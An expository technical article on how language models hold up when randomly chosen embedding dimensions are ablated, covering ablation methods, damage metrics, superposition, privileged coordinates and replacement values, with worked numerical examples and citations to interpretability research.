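# Robustness of language model representations to random ablation of embedding dimensions

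## What embedding dimensions are and what it means to ablate them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The model represents each token by a vector, an ordered list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Each position in that list is an embedding dimension. Ablating a dimension means replacing its value with a number that doesn't depend on the text. In a random ablation experiment, the researcher ablates randomly chosen dimensions and measures how much worse the model then predicts.

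Random ablation experiments address the old question of whether a neural network stores a given piece of information in a few places or spreads it over many. If a model predicts almost as well after losing a random half of its dimensions, its predictions can't have depended much on that particular half. How much more researchers can conclude depends on what happens to a vector inside the model and what values they substituted for the lost ones.

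### From token to prediction

When a language model processes the text "The cat sat on the", it first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which Radford, Wu and colleagues describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), this table has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. The last token, "the", therefore enters the network as 768 numbers, which don't yet contain any information about the cat.

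From here on the vector is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and note that others often call it simply the "embedding", which is where the phrase "embedding dimension" gets its wider use. The network, a transformer, consists of layers, and each layer holds two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The feed-forward block works on the one vector alone. Both add their output to the stream:

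x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with two blocks each, and every block adds its output to the vector, so the last vector is the sum of the first one and 24 additions. Overwriting a dimension after layer 6 erases what the embedding and the first twelve blocks added to it, but the remaining twelve blocks can still add to it.

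Current models normalise the stream before it enters each block, bringing its numbers to a standard scale. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes layer normalisation as subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, then multiplying each entry by a learned scale and adding a learned offset. RMSNorm, a simpler variant, skips the subtraction and the offset and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In both cases each output depends on every input, so changing one dimension slightly rescales all the others.

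After the last layer, the model normalises its output vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Systems for search or classification skip this step and use the final vector as a summary of the text.

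The number of embedding dimensions varies widely between models. The largest GPT-2 has 1,600. Meta's Llama 3 has 4,096 in the version with 8 billion parameters, 8,192 in the 70-billion version and 16,384 in the 405-billion version (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Llama 3.1 8B also has 4,096, but *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists them as "neurons". This can cause confusion, because Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve "neuron" for the values inside a feed-forward block after its non-linear step. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of those in each of its 32 layers, and ablating 10% of them is a very different experiment from ablating 10% of the embedding dimensions.

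A dimension also differs from a direction, which is any line through the space of vectors and usually mixes many dimensions. A model need not keep one concept per dimension because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Overwriting a dimension

Belinkov and Glass (2018) surveyed the field in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* and found that the most common method was to train a small classifier to predict a property, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the network may not use it. In one example, a classifier identified the tense from a translation system's vectors about 90% of the time, while the system's translations had the correct tense only 79% of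 the time. Ablation tests more directly whether the network uses the information, because researchers change the vector and record what happens to the output.

The standard form is mean ablation. Write xᵢ for the value of dimension i, and μᵢ for the average of that dimension over some reference set of texts. The new value is

x′ᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)μᵢ

where mᵢ is 0 if the researcher ablates dimension i and 1 if not. The list of zeros and ones is the mask, and the share of zeros in it is the ablation fraction, p. Zero ablation uses the same formula with every μᵢ set to zero. Truncation deletes the chosen entries, so the vector becomes shorter. It suits final representations that a search engine will compare with one another, but not the inside of an unmodified network, where the next matrix expects a fixed number of inputs.

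Suppose a token has the vector (2, −1, 6, 0.5), the reference averages are (0.5, −0.5, 5, 0), and the mask is (1, 0, 0, 1). The mask ablates the middle two of the four dimensions, so p = 0.5. The last column of the table gives the value of the first dimension, which the mask keeps, divided by the root mean square of its vector.

| Treatment | Resulting vector | First dimension after RMS division |
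|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1, 6, 0.5) | 0.62 |
| Mean ablation | (2, −0.5, 5, 0.5) | 0.74 |
| Zero ablation | (2, 0, 0, 0.5) | 1.94 |
| Truncation | (2, 0.5) | 1.37 |

The third dimension is large for nearly every text, averaging 5. Mean ablation changes it by 1 and zero ablation by 6. Because of normalisation, zero ablation also triples the size of a dimension that was not ablated. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero ablation can move a model away from the values it normally produces, but experiments are needed to determine how much this distorts the results.

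Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, observe that mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference texts. If all those texts are in French, the averages still contain the information that a text is French, so the experiment cannot show where the model stores it.

### What the experimenter has to decide

The first choice the formula leaves open is which vector to ablate. It could be the token embedding, the residual stream at some layer, the output of a single block before the model adds it to the stream, or the final representation. Ablating the final representation can only affect the readout, but the effects of an early ablation pass through every later layer, and those layers may amplify or repair the damage.

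The researcher must also choose which token positions to ablate. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last position has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, and the model predicts the next token from there. Ablating only that position leaves the earlier vectors intact, so later attention blocks can retrieve the removed information from them. Ablating all positions prevents this.

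Using the same mask for every text and every layer in effect gives the model a narrower residual stream. Drawing a new mask at each layer ablates more dimensions overall than the ablation fraction suggests. With p = 0.1 and 12 layers, the chance that a given dimension is never ablated is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28%. There are more than 10²²⁹ ways to pick 384 dimensions out of 768, and a result from a single mask may depend partly on which dimensions it happens to include, so a careful study reports the average and the spread over several masks.

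Computing μᵢ also requires choosing how many texts to use, what kind, and whether to average over all positions together or over each position separately.

Miller and colleagues examined related experiments that ablate whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks to test an explanation of how a model does some task. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of methodological choices, and the scores were highly sensitive to differences that looked insignificant. Random ablation of dimensions involves most of the same choices, so its results are probably sensitive to them too. A statement such as "the model tolerates the loss of 30% of its dimensions" is hard to interpret without knowing which vector, positions, masks and averages were used.

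### Measuring the damage

**Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts a text. Lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over four options each time. If ablation halves all three probabilities, perplexity rises to 8.

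**KL divergence** compares the probability distribution before ablation, P, with the one after it, Q, by summing P × ln(P/Q) over the vocabulary. If the intact model continues "The cat sat on the" with "mat", "floor" or "roof" at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the ablated model gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.19. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and any change makes it positive, even one that improves the prediction.

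**Top-1 agreement** is the share of positions at which both versions rank the same token first. In the example, they disagree because the ablated version ranks "floor" above "mat". If they agree at 83 of 100 positions, top-1 agreement is 83%.

**Task accuracy** is the share of correct answers on a test, such as 80 out of 100 multiple-choice questions. **Relative performance** is the score after ablation divided by the score before it, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75. With four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%, so a model that started at 80% and lost everything relevant to the test would still have a relative performance of about 0.31.

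Perplexity can change much more than accuracy. Radford and colleagues tested their models on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. Between the smallest and the largest model, perplexity fell by a factor of four, from 35.1 to 8.6, while accuracy rose only from 46% to 63%. Similarly, damaging a model may shift its probabilities a good deal before its top-ranked answer changes. A robustness claim based on accuracy alone is therefore weaker than one based on perplexity or KL divergence.

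### Localised, distributed, redundant

The terms used to interpret these numbers are older than language models of this kind. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) used "local representation" for the most straightforward way to store things in a network, with one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. They thought a network could still have specialised parts, such as separate modules for mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns within each module.

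Information in an embedding is localised if one or a few dimensions carry it, so that losing those dimensions loses the information. It is distributed if it is spread over many dimensions that each contribute a little, and redundant if it can be recovered from many different subsets of the dimensions. Distributed information can still be lost when dimensions are removed, because it is not necessarily redundant, though people often conflate the two. For example, suppose a vector has to store two numbers, a = 5 and b = 2, and then loses its second dimension.

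| Stored values | Vector | What remains without the second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | (5, 2) | a is intact, b is gone |
| a + b, a − b | (7, 3) | only the sum, 7; neither number is certain |
| a + b, a − b, a + 2b | (7, 3, 9) | everything: 9 − 7 gives b = 2, and 7 − 2 gives a = 5 |

The first code is localised. The second is distributed in Hinton and colleagues' sense, since both dimensions take part in storing both numbers, but it is not redundant, because losing either dimension makes both numbers uncertain. The third is also distributed, and it is the only one of the three that is redundant, which requires an extra dimension. A code can also be redundant without mixing the numbers. The vector (5, 2, 5, 2) stores two copies of each number, so both can be recovered after the loss of any one dimension, but the 2 cannot be recovered if the second and fourth dimensions are both lost.

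Real cases are less clean because partial recovery is possible. If a and b tend to be of similar size, half their sum, 3.5, is a fair guess for each. The model may also fail to recover information that the remaining dimensions still contain. Suppose a later layer computes a as half the sum of the first two stored values, (7 + 3)/2 = 5, and doesn't use the third. If the average of a − b over the reference texts is 0, mean ablation of the second dimension changes the result to 3.5. A new classifier trained on the two remaining dimensions could still find the exact answer, 5, but the layer can't because its weights are fixed.

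## What simple mathematics predicts

A model's logits are weighted sums of the entries in its final vector, so elementary probability gives both the average effect of ablating random entries and how much that effect varies from one mask to the next. The average is the same whether one dimension carries all the information or thousands share it, so only the variation between masks can distinguish the two cases.

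### The average and the spread

Consider the margin by which the logit of "mat" exceeds the logit of "floor" after "The cat sat on the". Let wᵢ be the difference between the two tokens' weights on dimension i. Measured from the margin that the average vector would give, the score is

s = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d, where cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Each cᵢ is the contribution of one dimension. Mean ablation replaces xᵢ by μᵢ, which turns cᵢ into zero, so the score after ablation is s′ = Σmᵢcᵢ. Suppose the researcher decides separately for each dimension, ablating it with probability p. Then mᵢ is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1 − p, and because mᵢ² = mᵢ, its variance is (1 − p) − (1 − p)² = p(1 − p). Averages add up, and so do the variances of independent terms, which gives

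average of s′ = (1 − p)s

variance of s′ = p(1 − p)Σcᵢ²

The derivation assumes only that the mask draws are independent, so the contributions can be correlated in any way. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) contains the same derivation for dropout, a training method that sets random values inside a network to zero. Dropout usually divides the surviving values by 1 − p, which restores the average to s and changes the factor in the variance to p/(1 − p).

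| Dimensions sharing the score equally | Average score at p = 0.5 | Standard deviation between masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5s | 0.5s |
| 16 | 0.5s | 0.125s |
| 256 | 0.5s | 0.031s |
| 4,096 | 0.5s | 0.008s |

With one dimension, half the masks leave the score s intact and half remove it, but with 4,096 dimensions, nearly every mask leaves between 0.48s and 0.52s. Ablating exactly half the dimensions, instead of flipping a coin for each, slightly reduces the spread. If all 4,096 contributions are equal, every such mask leaves exactly 0.5s.

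The spread between masks is informative only if researchers measure it for each prediction separately. Suppose a model stored 1,000 facts in 1,000 separate dimensions. At p = 0.5, each mask would erase about 500 of them, so accuracy over all the facts would average 50%, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points between masks. This would look like the steady loss of a distributed code, even though each mask would either erase a fact completely or leave it intact.

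### Why damage can start late

Dividing the average of s′ by its standard deviation gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

(1 − p)s / √(p(1 − p)Σcᵢ²) = R√((1 − p)/p), where R = s/√(Σcᵢ²)

If n dimensions contribute equally and the others contribute nothing, R is √n, so it is 1 when only one dimension contributes and 64 when 4,096 contribute equally. Real contributions are probably a mix of positive and negative values that partly cancel. If 4,096 contributions have a root mean square of 1 but an average of only 0.1, their sum s is 409.6, √(Σcᵢ²) is 64, and R, the ratio of the two, is 6.4. If these contributions follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 54% of the dimensions favour "mat" and 46% favour "floor".

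A weighted sum of many independently masked values is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, as *On Fast Dropout and its Applicability to Recurrent Networks* (2013) explains for dropout. This approximation gives the chance that a random mask reverses the margin, assuming that the average vector favours neither token. It needs many contributions of comparable size. The last column is for a score that depends on one dimension, so its values come directly from the mask instead.

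| p | Signal-to-noise ratio for R = 6.4 | Chance that "floor" overtakes "mat" | Chance of losing a score carried by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 | negligible | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.6% | 90% |
| 0.97 | 1.1 | 13% | 97% |

With 90% of the dimensions ablated, the model still scores "mat" higher under about 98% of masks. Ablating 97% makes failure about eight times as common. A distributed code should therefore produce a flat curve followed by a steep drop, even without a mechanism for repairing damage. If one dimension carries the whole score, the curve has no flat part, because the chance of losing that dimension is p.

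A benchmark mixes predictions with different values of R, so its curve should bend more gently than the curve for a single margin. A prediction with R = 2 fails for 2% of masks at p = 0.5 and for 25% at p = 0.9. The correct token must also score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so one close competitor can change the answer.

### What normalisation does to the scores

These formulas apply to a vector that the model has already normalised. If the researcher ablates the vector just before the final normalisation, the scores shrink less. Suppose every dimension averages zero over the reference texts and the vector's energy, the sum of its squared entries, is spread evenly. Ablation then leaves a share 1 − p of the energy, and the root mean square falls to √(1 − p) of its old value. RMSNorm divides by this smaller number, so the average score becomes

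(1 − p)s / √(1 − p) = √(1 − p) × s

At p = 0.5 that is 0.71s instead of 0.5s. Apart from random variation between masks, the same factor multiplies every logit, so the token ranking stays the same while the model's confidence falls. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example become 1.41, 0.71 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. Top-1 agreement is still perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.02. Normalisation also rescales the noise, so it doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio or the chance that two tokens swap places.

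Trained models appear to use this effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a feed-forward neuron that writes a large vector into the residual stream along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. The neuron hardly affects any logit directly, but it enlarges the residual vector, so the final layer normalisation shrinks the other components. Activating the neuron flattened the next-token distribution and left the order of the tokens largely unchanged. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) held the normalisation's divisor fixed and compared six such neurons with 100 randomly selected ones. Some of the six kept only a small fraction of their total effect on the output. When *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the output, a measure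 of its uncertainty, changed much more in relative terms than the prediction loss did.

Ablating embedding dimensions can accidentally trigger the same mechanism. If the ablated dimensions contain a lot of energy that no logit depends on, the logits grow and the model may become more confident. The factor of 0.71 also depends on the averages being zero. If half the energy lies in the averages, which mean ablation preserves, the factor at p = 0.5 is 0.58, and the constant part of each logit grows by about 15%. The prediction then moves towards what the model would predict from the average vector.

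### Where the formulas stop holding

The derivation assumes a linear readout and a single intervention. Both assumptions hold for the normalised final vector, but either may fail inside the network.

After an ablation at layer 6, the vector still passes through nonlinear attention and feed-forward blocks, so the effect of ablating two dimensions together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For a small enough change, a researcher could use the same formulas with the slope of the score with respect to xᵢ in place of wᵢ. But overwriting half the dimensions is a large change, and the slopes at the new vector may be quite different from those at the original vector.

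The effects of repeated interventions compound. In the earlier example, which applies a new mask at each of 12 layers, an average of 28% of what the first layer wrote reaches the end directly, compared with 90% of what the last layer wrote. No single factor 1 − p describes both. The formulas are still a useful baseline inside the network, because a result far from them is evidence that later layers amplify or repair the damage.

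### Superposition

The sums above describe one score, but a model's vector represents many properties of a text at once, such as whether the text is in French or mentions a dog. Interpretability researchers call these properties features and often model each one as a direction. The vector is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means representing more features than dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular.

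Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks represented the two most important features and did not represent the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning each was usually zero, the networks represented more of them, at first by giving pairs of features exactly opposite directions.

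Two features can be stored in opposite directions because they are rarely active at the same time. If neither feature is ever negative, a single number can store them as f₁ − f₂. When only one is active, a stored 3 means that f₁ is 3, and a stored −2 means that f₂ is 2. The code fails when both are active, but if each appears independently in 1% of texts, that happens in only 0.01% of them. Reading the features back requires a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) points out that the error with a ReLU almost vanishes as the features become sparser, while any linear readout of the two leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The paper therefore defines superposition relative to a class of readouts. The directions must overlap, and one readout from the class must recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

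When directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Random ablation increases this interference, even between directions that were perpendicular. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) are perpendicular because the products of their entries, 1, −1, 1 and −1, add up to zero. Removing the second and fourth dimensions turns both vectors into (1, 1), while removing the third and fourth leaves them perpendicular. For two perpendicular directions spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the interference is typically 1.6% of the surviving signal at p = 0.5 and 9% at p = 0.97. If 100 other features of equal strength are active, their random interference adds up to about ten times as much, or 16% and 89%. These percentages correspond to the signal-to-noise ratios of 6.4 and 1.1 in the table above, so a vector with about 100 active features would give R = 6.4.

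Some evidence suggests that language models are crowded in this way. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that a model must represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. They distinguish weak superposition, where a network represents only the most frequent features, without interference, from strong superposition, where it represents all features, with overlap. In their toy model with strong superposition, the squared overlaps and the loss both fell in inverse proportion to the width, and four families of open models fitted this pattern. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that, in a similar toy model, the network gradually goes from representing some features to all of them as it widens. Above a critical width, the loss falls inversely with the width and grows roughly with the square of the number of active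 features.

If the same pattern holds for language models, training a model at half the width would double this part of the loss. A model ablated to half its width should do worse, since it keeps an arrangement of directions it learned for the full width.

### Rotation and the choice of coordinates

Even without superposition, a feature may involve many dimensions because of how the space is rotated. Suppose a vector, measured from its average, is (8, 0, 0, 0), and the readout weights are (1, 0, 0, 0). The score is 8 and comes entirely from the first dimension. A rotation can turn the vector into (4, 4, 4, 4) and the weights into (½, ½, ½, ½). Each dimension then contributes 2, and the score is still 8. Ablating two of the four dimensions in the original coordinates leaves a score of 0 if the first dimension is one of them and 8 otherwise. In the rotated coordinates, it always leaves 4.

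The two versions contain exactly the same information, because rotating back recovers the original vector. Only the choice of coordinates makes one localised and the other distributed. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation would reduce the standard deviation between masks at p = 0.5 from 0.5s to about 0.014s. This is a little more than the 0.008s in the first table because the contributions would not be perfectly equal. Shi and colleagues make a related point that a rotation can produce neurons that respond to several unrelated features, even while all the feature directions remain perpendicular. Such neurons are therefore not necessarily a sign of superposition, though people often take them as one.

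Random ablation therefore tests how closely a model's information is aligned with its coordinates, not how many directions the model uses. A model could store a fact in a single direction and keep it under almost any random mask, yet lose it completely if a researcher removed that direction. Robustness to random ablation should be expected by default. If nothing about a model favours particular coordinates, its features will point in roughly arbitrary directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, estimate that a feature would then contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d dimensions, or one part in 64 for d = 4,096.

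The same researchers checked that a trained transformer works equally well in other coordinates. They took a model with 200 million parameters, modified so that its normalisation treated all coordinates alike, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and barely changed after it. Methods for shrinking models also rely on this freedom to change coordinates.

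### Why some coordinates may be privileged

A coordinate is privileged if something about the model or its training makes it behave differently from an arbitrary direction. Elhage and colleagues found privileged coordinates in their models, where a few dimensions had far larger values than the rest. They measured this effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell-shaped distribution and higher when there are more extreme values. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

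Layer normalisation can't be the main cause of the extreme values. Subtracting the mean does single out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and the learned scales let training turn individual coordinates up or down. But when Elhage and colleagues trained a model without the subtraction and with one scale shared by all coordinates, the extreme values were just as prominent. They also found strong evidence against rounding errors as the cause. That left Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the model's weights during training, as the main suspect.

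Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, whichever coordinates the researcher uses. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. If the gradient is (1, 0) and the step size is 0.01, the weights move by (0.01, 0), a distance of 0.01. Rotating the problem by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (0.71, 0.71), and the weights then move by (0.01, 0.01), a distance of 0.014. Adam therefore takes a longer step when the gradient lies between the axes than when it lies along one, even though the problem is the same. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that two rotated versions of the same transformer diverge under Adam from the first step.

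Two experiments support the suspicion that this creates privileged coordinates. On the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus report training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each kind of optimiser. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, which seems too strong for one very small model. But *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by changing Adam itself. Its variant, OrthoAdam, computes the running estimates in rotated coordinates, and the extreme values effectively disappeared.

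Privileged coordinates matter for random ablation partly because they violate the assumption that energy is spread evenly across dimensions. Suppose 10 of 4,096 dimensions average zero but are typically 20 times as large as the others. They then hold about half of the vector's energy. At p = 0.5, a mask that keeps all ten leaves a large root mean square, so ablation and normalisation together multiply a score carried by the ordinary dimensions by 0.58. A mask that removes all ten leaves a small root mean square, and the factor is 0.99. The score would therefore vary widely between masks, even though it is distributed across many dimensions.

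### How many dimensions an output layer needs

A random mask also leaves the output layer with fewer dimensions, which limits the distributions it can produce. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) determines the minimum number of dimensions for distributions in which k tokens are equally likely and all others have probability zero. For a vocabulary of at least 2k + 2 tokens, a linear output layer followed by softmax can represent every such distribution with 2k dimensions, but not with fewer.

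The case k = 1 shows why 2k dimensions suffice. Suppose the tokens are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and token t has the output weights (t, t²). If the model's final vector is (6, −1), token t has the logit 6t − t², which is 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 for the first five tokens. Token 3 has the highest logit, and scaling up all the logits brings its probability as close to 1 as desired. Changing the vector can move the peak to any other token. For k tokens, the logits have to follow a polynomial with k equally high peaks, such as −(t − 2)²(t − 5)² for tokens 2 and 5. That polynomial has degree 2k, and each power of t uses one dimension.

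The proof that fewer than 2k dimensions are not enough uses Radon's theorem. Any h + 2 points in h dimensions can be split into two groups so that some weighted average of the first group equals some weighted average of the second. Treat the output weights of the tokens as points. If h is less than 2k, the smaller group has at most k tokens, and a model should be able to give them all the same top logit and every token in the other group a lower one. But the point shared by the two groups cannot have both the top logit and a lower one.

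A tiny change to a vector with the minimum number of dimensions can alter the prediction. In the example with two dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the largest weight is about 2.5 billion, while the winning token's score is only 1 higher than its neighbours' scores. Zucchet and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates small errors in the vector, using randomly drawn output weights and a width proportional to k × log(vocabulary size/k). A vector therefore needs spare dimensions to tolerate damage, as in the redundant code with three stored values.

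For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the exact bound allows at most k = 2,048 equally likely tokens. Mean ablation at p = 0.97 leaves about 123 dimensions that still vary with the text, which lowers the limit to about 60 tokens. An ablated model should fail well before it reaches this limit, because the bound assumes that the rest of the network can produce any vector, and the model's weights are not retrained after ablation.

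Many predictions need far fewer dimensions. Godey and Artzi (2026) show in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are in principle enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, regardless of vocabulary size. But such a solution may be hard to learn. They trained eight models that shared a 4,096-dimensional network but had output layers restricted to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest output layer needed about one sixteenth of the training to reach the final loss of the model with the narrowest. Part of a model's width may therefore help during training but be unnecessary afterwards, which would be another reason for random ablation to do little damage.

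*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) also suggests that width is not the main limit for ordinary text. In its evaluation sample, logits restricted to 2,560 dimensions, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, could fit the next-token distributions well. The trained model did not fit them as well as this width allows.

Ambiguous predictions are the most likely exception. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on text generated from known word statistics, and found that a larger embedding dimension helped considerably when many next words were possible but hardly at all when only one was. If ablation acts like reducing the embedding dimension, KL divergence should rise first at positions with many plausible next words. Their experiments changed the embedding dimension before training, so this prediction still needs to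 be tested on ablated models.

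## How the replacement value changes the result

Overwriting a dimension removes the information it carried about the text. It can also give later layers a vector unlike any they received during training, which may itself worsen the prediction. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can happen because the new value makes the model treat the text as a different text, or because it conflicts with the remaining values, causing later layers to produce abnormal results.

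Only the damage from deleting information shows where the model keeps it. Any replacement value that doesn't depend on the text deletes all the information the dimension carried. If two such values do different amounts of damage, the difference therefore comes from spoofing.

### How far the value moves

Suppose a dimension has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero ablation moves it by about 50 standard deviations, and mean ablation typically moves it by about one, although both delete the same information. For a dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, replacing x by a constant a gives

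average of (x − a)² = σ² + (μ − a)²

Replacing the value with the dimension's mean makes the second term zero. Resampling, which copies the dimension's value from another randomly chosen text, gives 2σ², so the value typically moves by about 1.4 standard deviations, but the new value is one that the dimension actually takes.

Some dimensions are more extreme than the one in this example. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a residual stream value in LLaMA2-13B that averaged −1,277.5 at the first token, with a standard deviation of 14.6 over 100 texts. Zero is more than 87 standard deviations from that mean. Setting this value and one other to zero after layer 4 raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting both to their means left it at 4.88. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm.

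A large displacement isn't always so destructive. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Zeroing the extreme values raised perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral 7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. They found no clear way to tell in advance which models would fail.

### Random attention neurons

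Zero should be a safer replacement for values that centre on it. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tested this on attention neurons, the values an attention head computes just before a matrix writes its output into the residual stream. Most of these values are distributed roughly symmetrically around zero. The researchers ablated random neurons in steps of 10%, using three random selections, and evaluated the language models on 100,000 tokens.

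They compared zero and the mean with a "peak" value, the middle of the fullest bin in a histogram of the neuron's values. They also tried resampling from inputs made of random characters, random tokens or text generated by a language model. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B, with cross-entropy loss converted to perplexity. Accuracy is the share of positions where the model ranks the actual next token first.

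| Replacement | Accuracy at p = 0.5 | Perplexity at p = 0.5 | Accuracy at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% | 6.6 | 60.1% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 10.5 | 11.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 11.4 | 10.8% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 12.1 | 9.5% |
| Resampled, random characters | 27.0% | 92 | 1.0% |
| Resampled, random tokens | 26.1% | 111 | 7.4% |
| Resampled, generated text | 17.9% | 358 | 4.1% |

The peak value did slightly better than the mean, but this order doesn't hold for every model. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, accuracy at p = 0.9 was 11.2% with zero, 10.5% with the mean and 6.4% with the peak. In a vision transformer, the results for the three constants did not differ significantly.

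The linear formulas from the previous section suggest why resampling is so much worse. If all the replacement values come from one other text, whose score is s_other, then

average of s′ = (1 − p)s + p × s_other

At p = 0.5, the readout receives an even mixture of two texts, and the wrong text can determine the prediction. With mean ablation, the second text contributes nothing to the score, so the score shrinks without changing sign. This reasoning applies only roughly to an experiment that ablated neurons inside the network, where some of the damage may have come from taking the new values from nonsense.

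Later work supports the idea that replacing units with zero and replacing them with their mean give similar results when the means are small. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most associated with each grammatical phenomenon it tested. Across phenomena, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in most of the models, whose units had means very close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means often differed significantly from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B reduced performance on school mathematics problems by 41% with zeros and 36% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the test questions.

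### The constant that does the least damage

For a linear score, the mean is the constant that minimises the expected squared error, as the displacement formula shows. When later layers are nonlinear, another constant may do less damage. Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimises the expected difference between the ablated and intact models' predictions. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

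No replacement that ignores the text can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because the expected loss of a random replacement is a weighted average of the losses of the constants it could take.

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant caused 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as resampling it and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. For a typical component, spoofing therefore accounted for about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation.

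Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names, so it changes little else. Of the other methods, optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely, because even the best constant may mislead the model. It also takes a lot of compute when used for random ablation, because the best value for one dimension depends on which others the mask includes. An experiment with 20 masks at each of five ablation fractions would need 100 separate optimisations. The fitted constants could also improve the model's performance by pushing it towards answers that are common in the task.

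### Keeping only a small part

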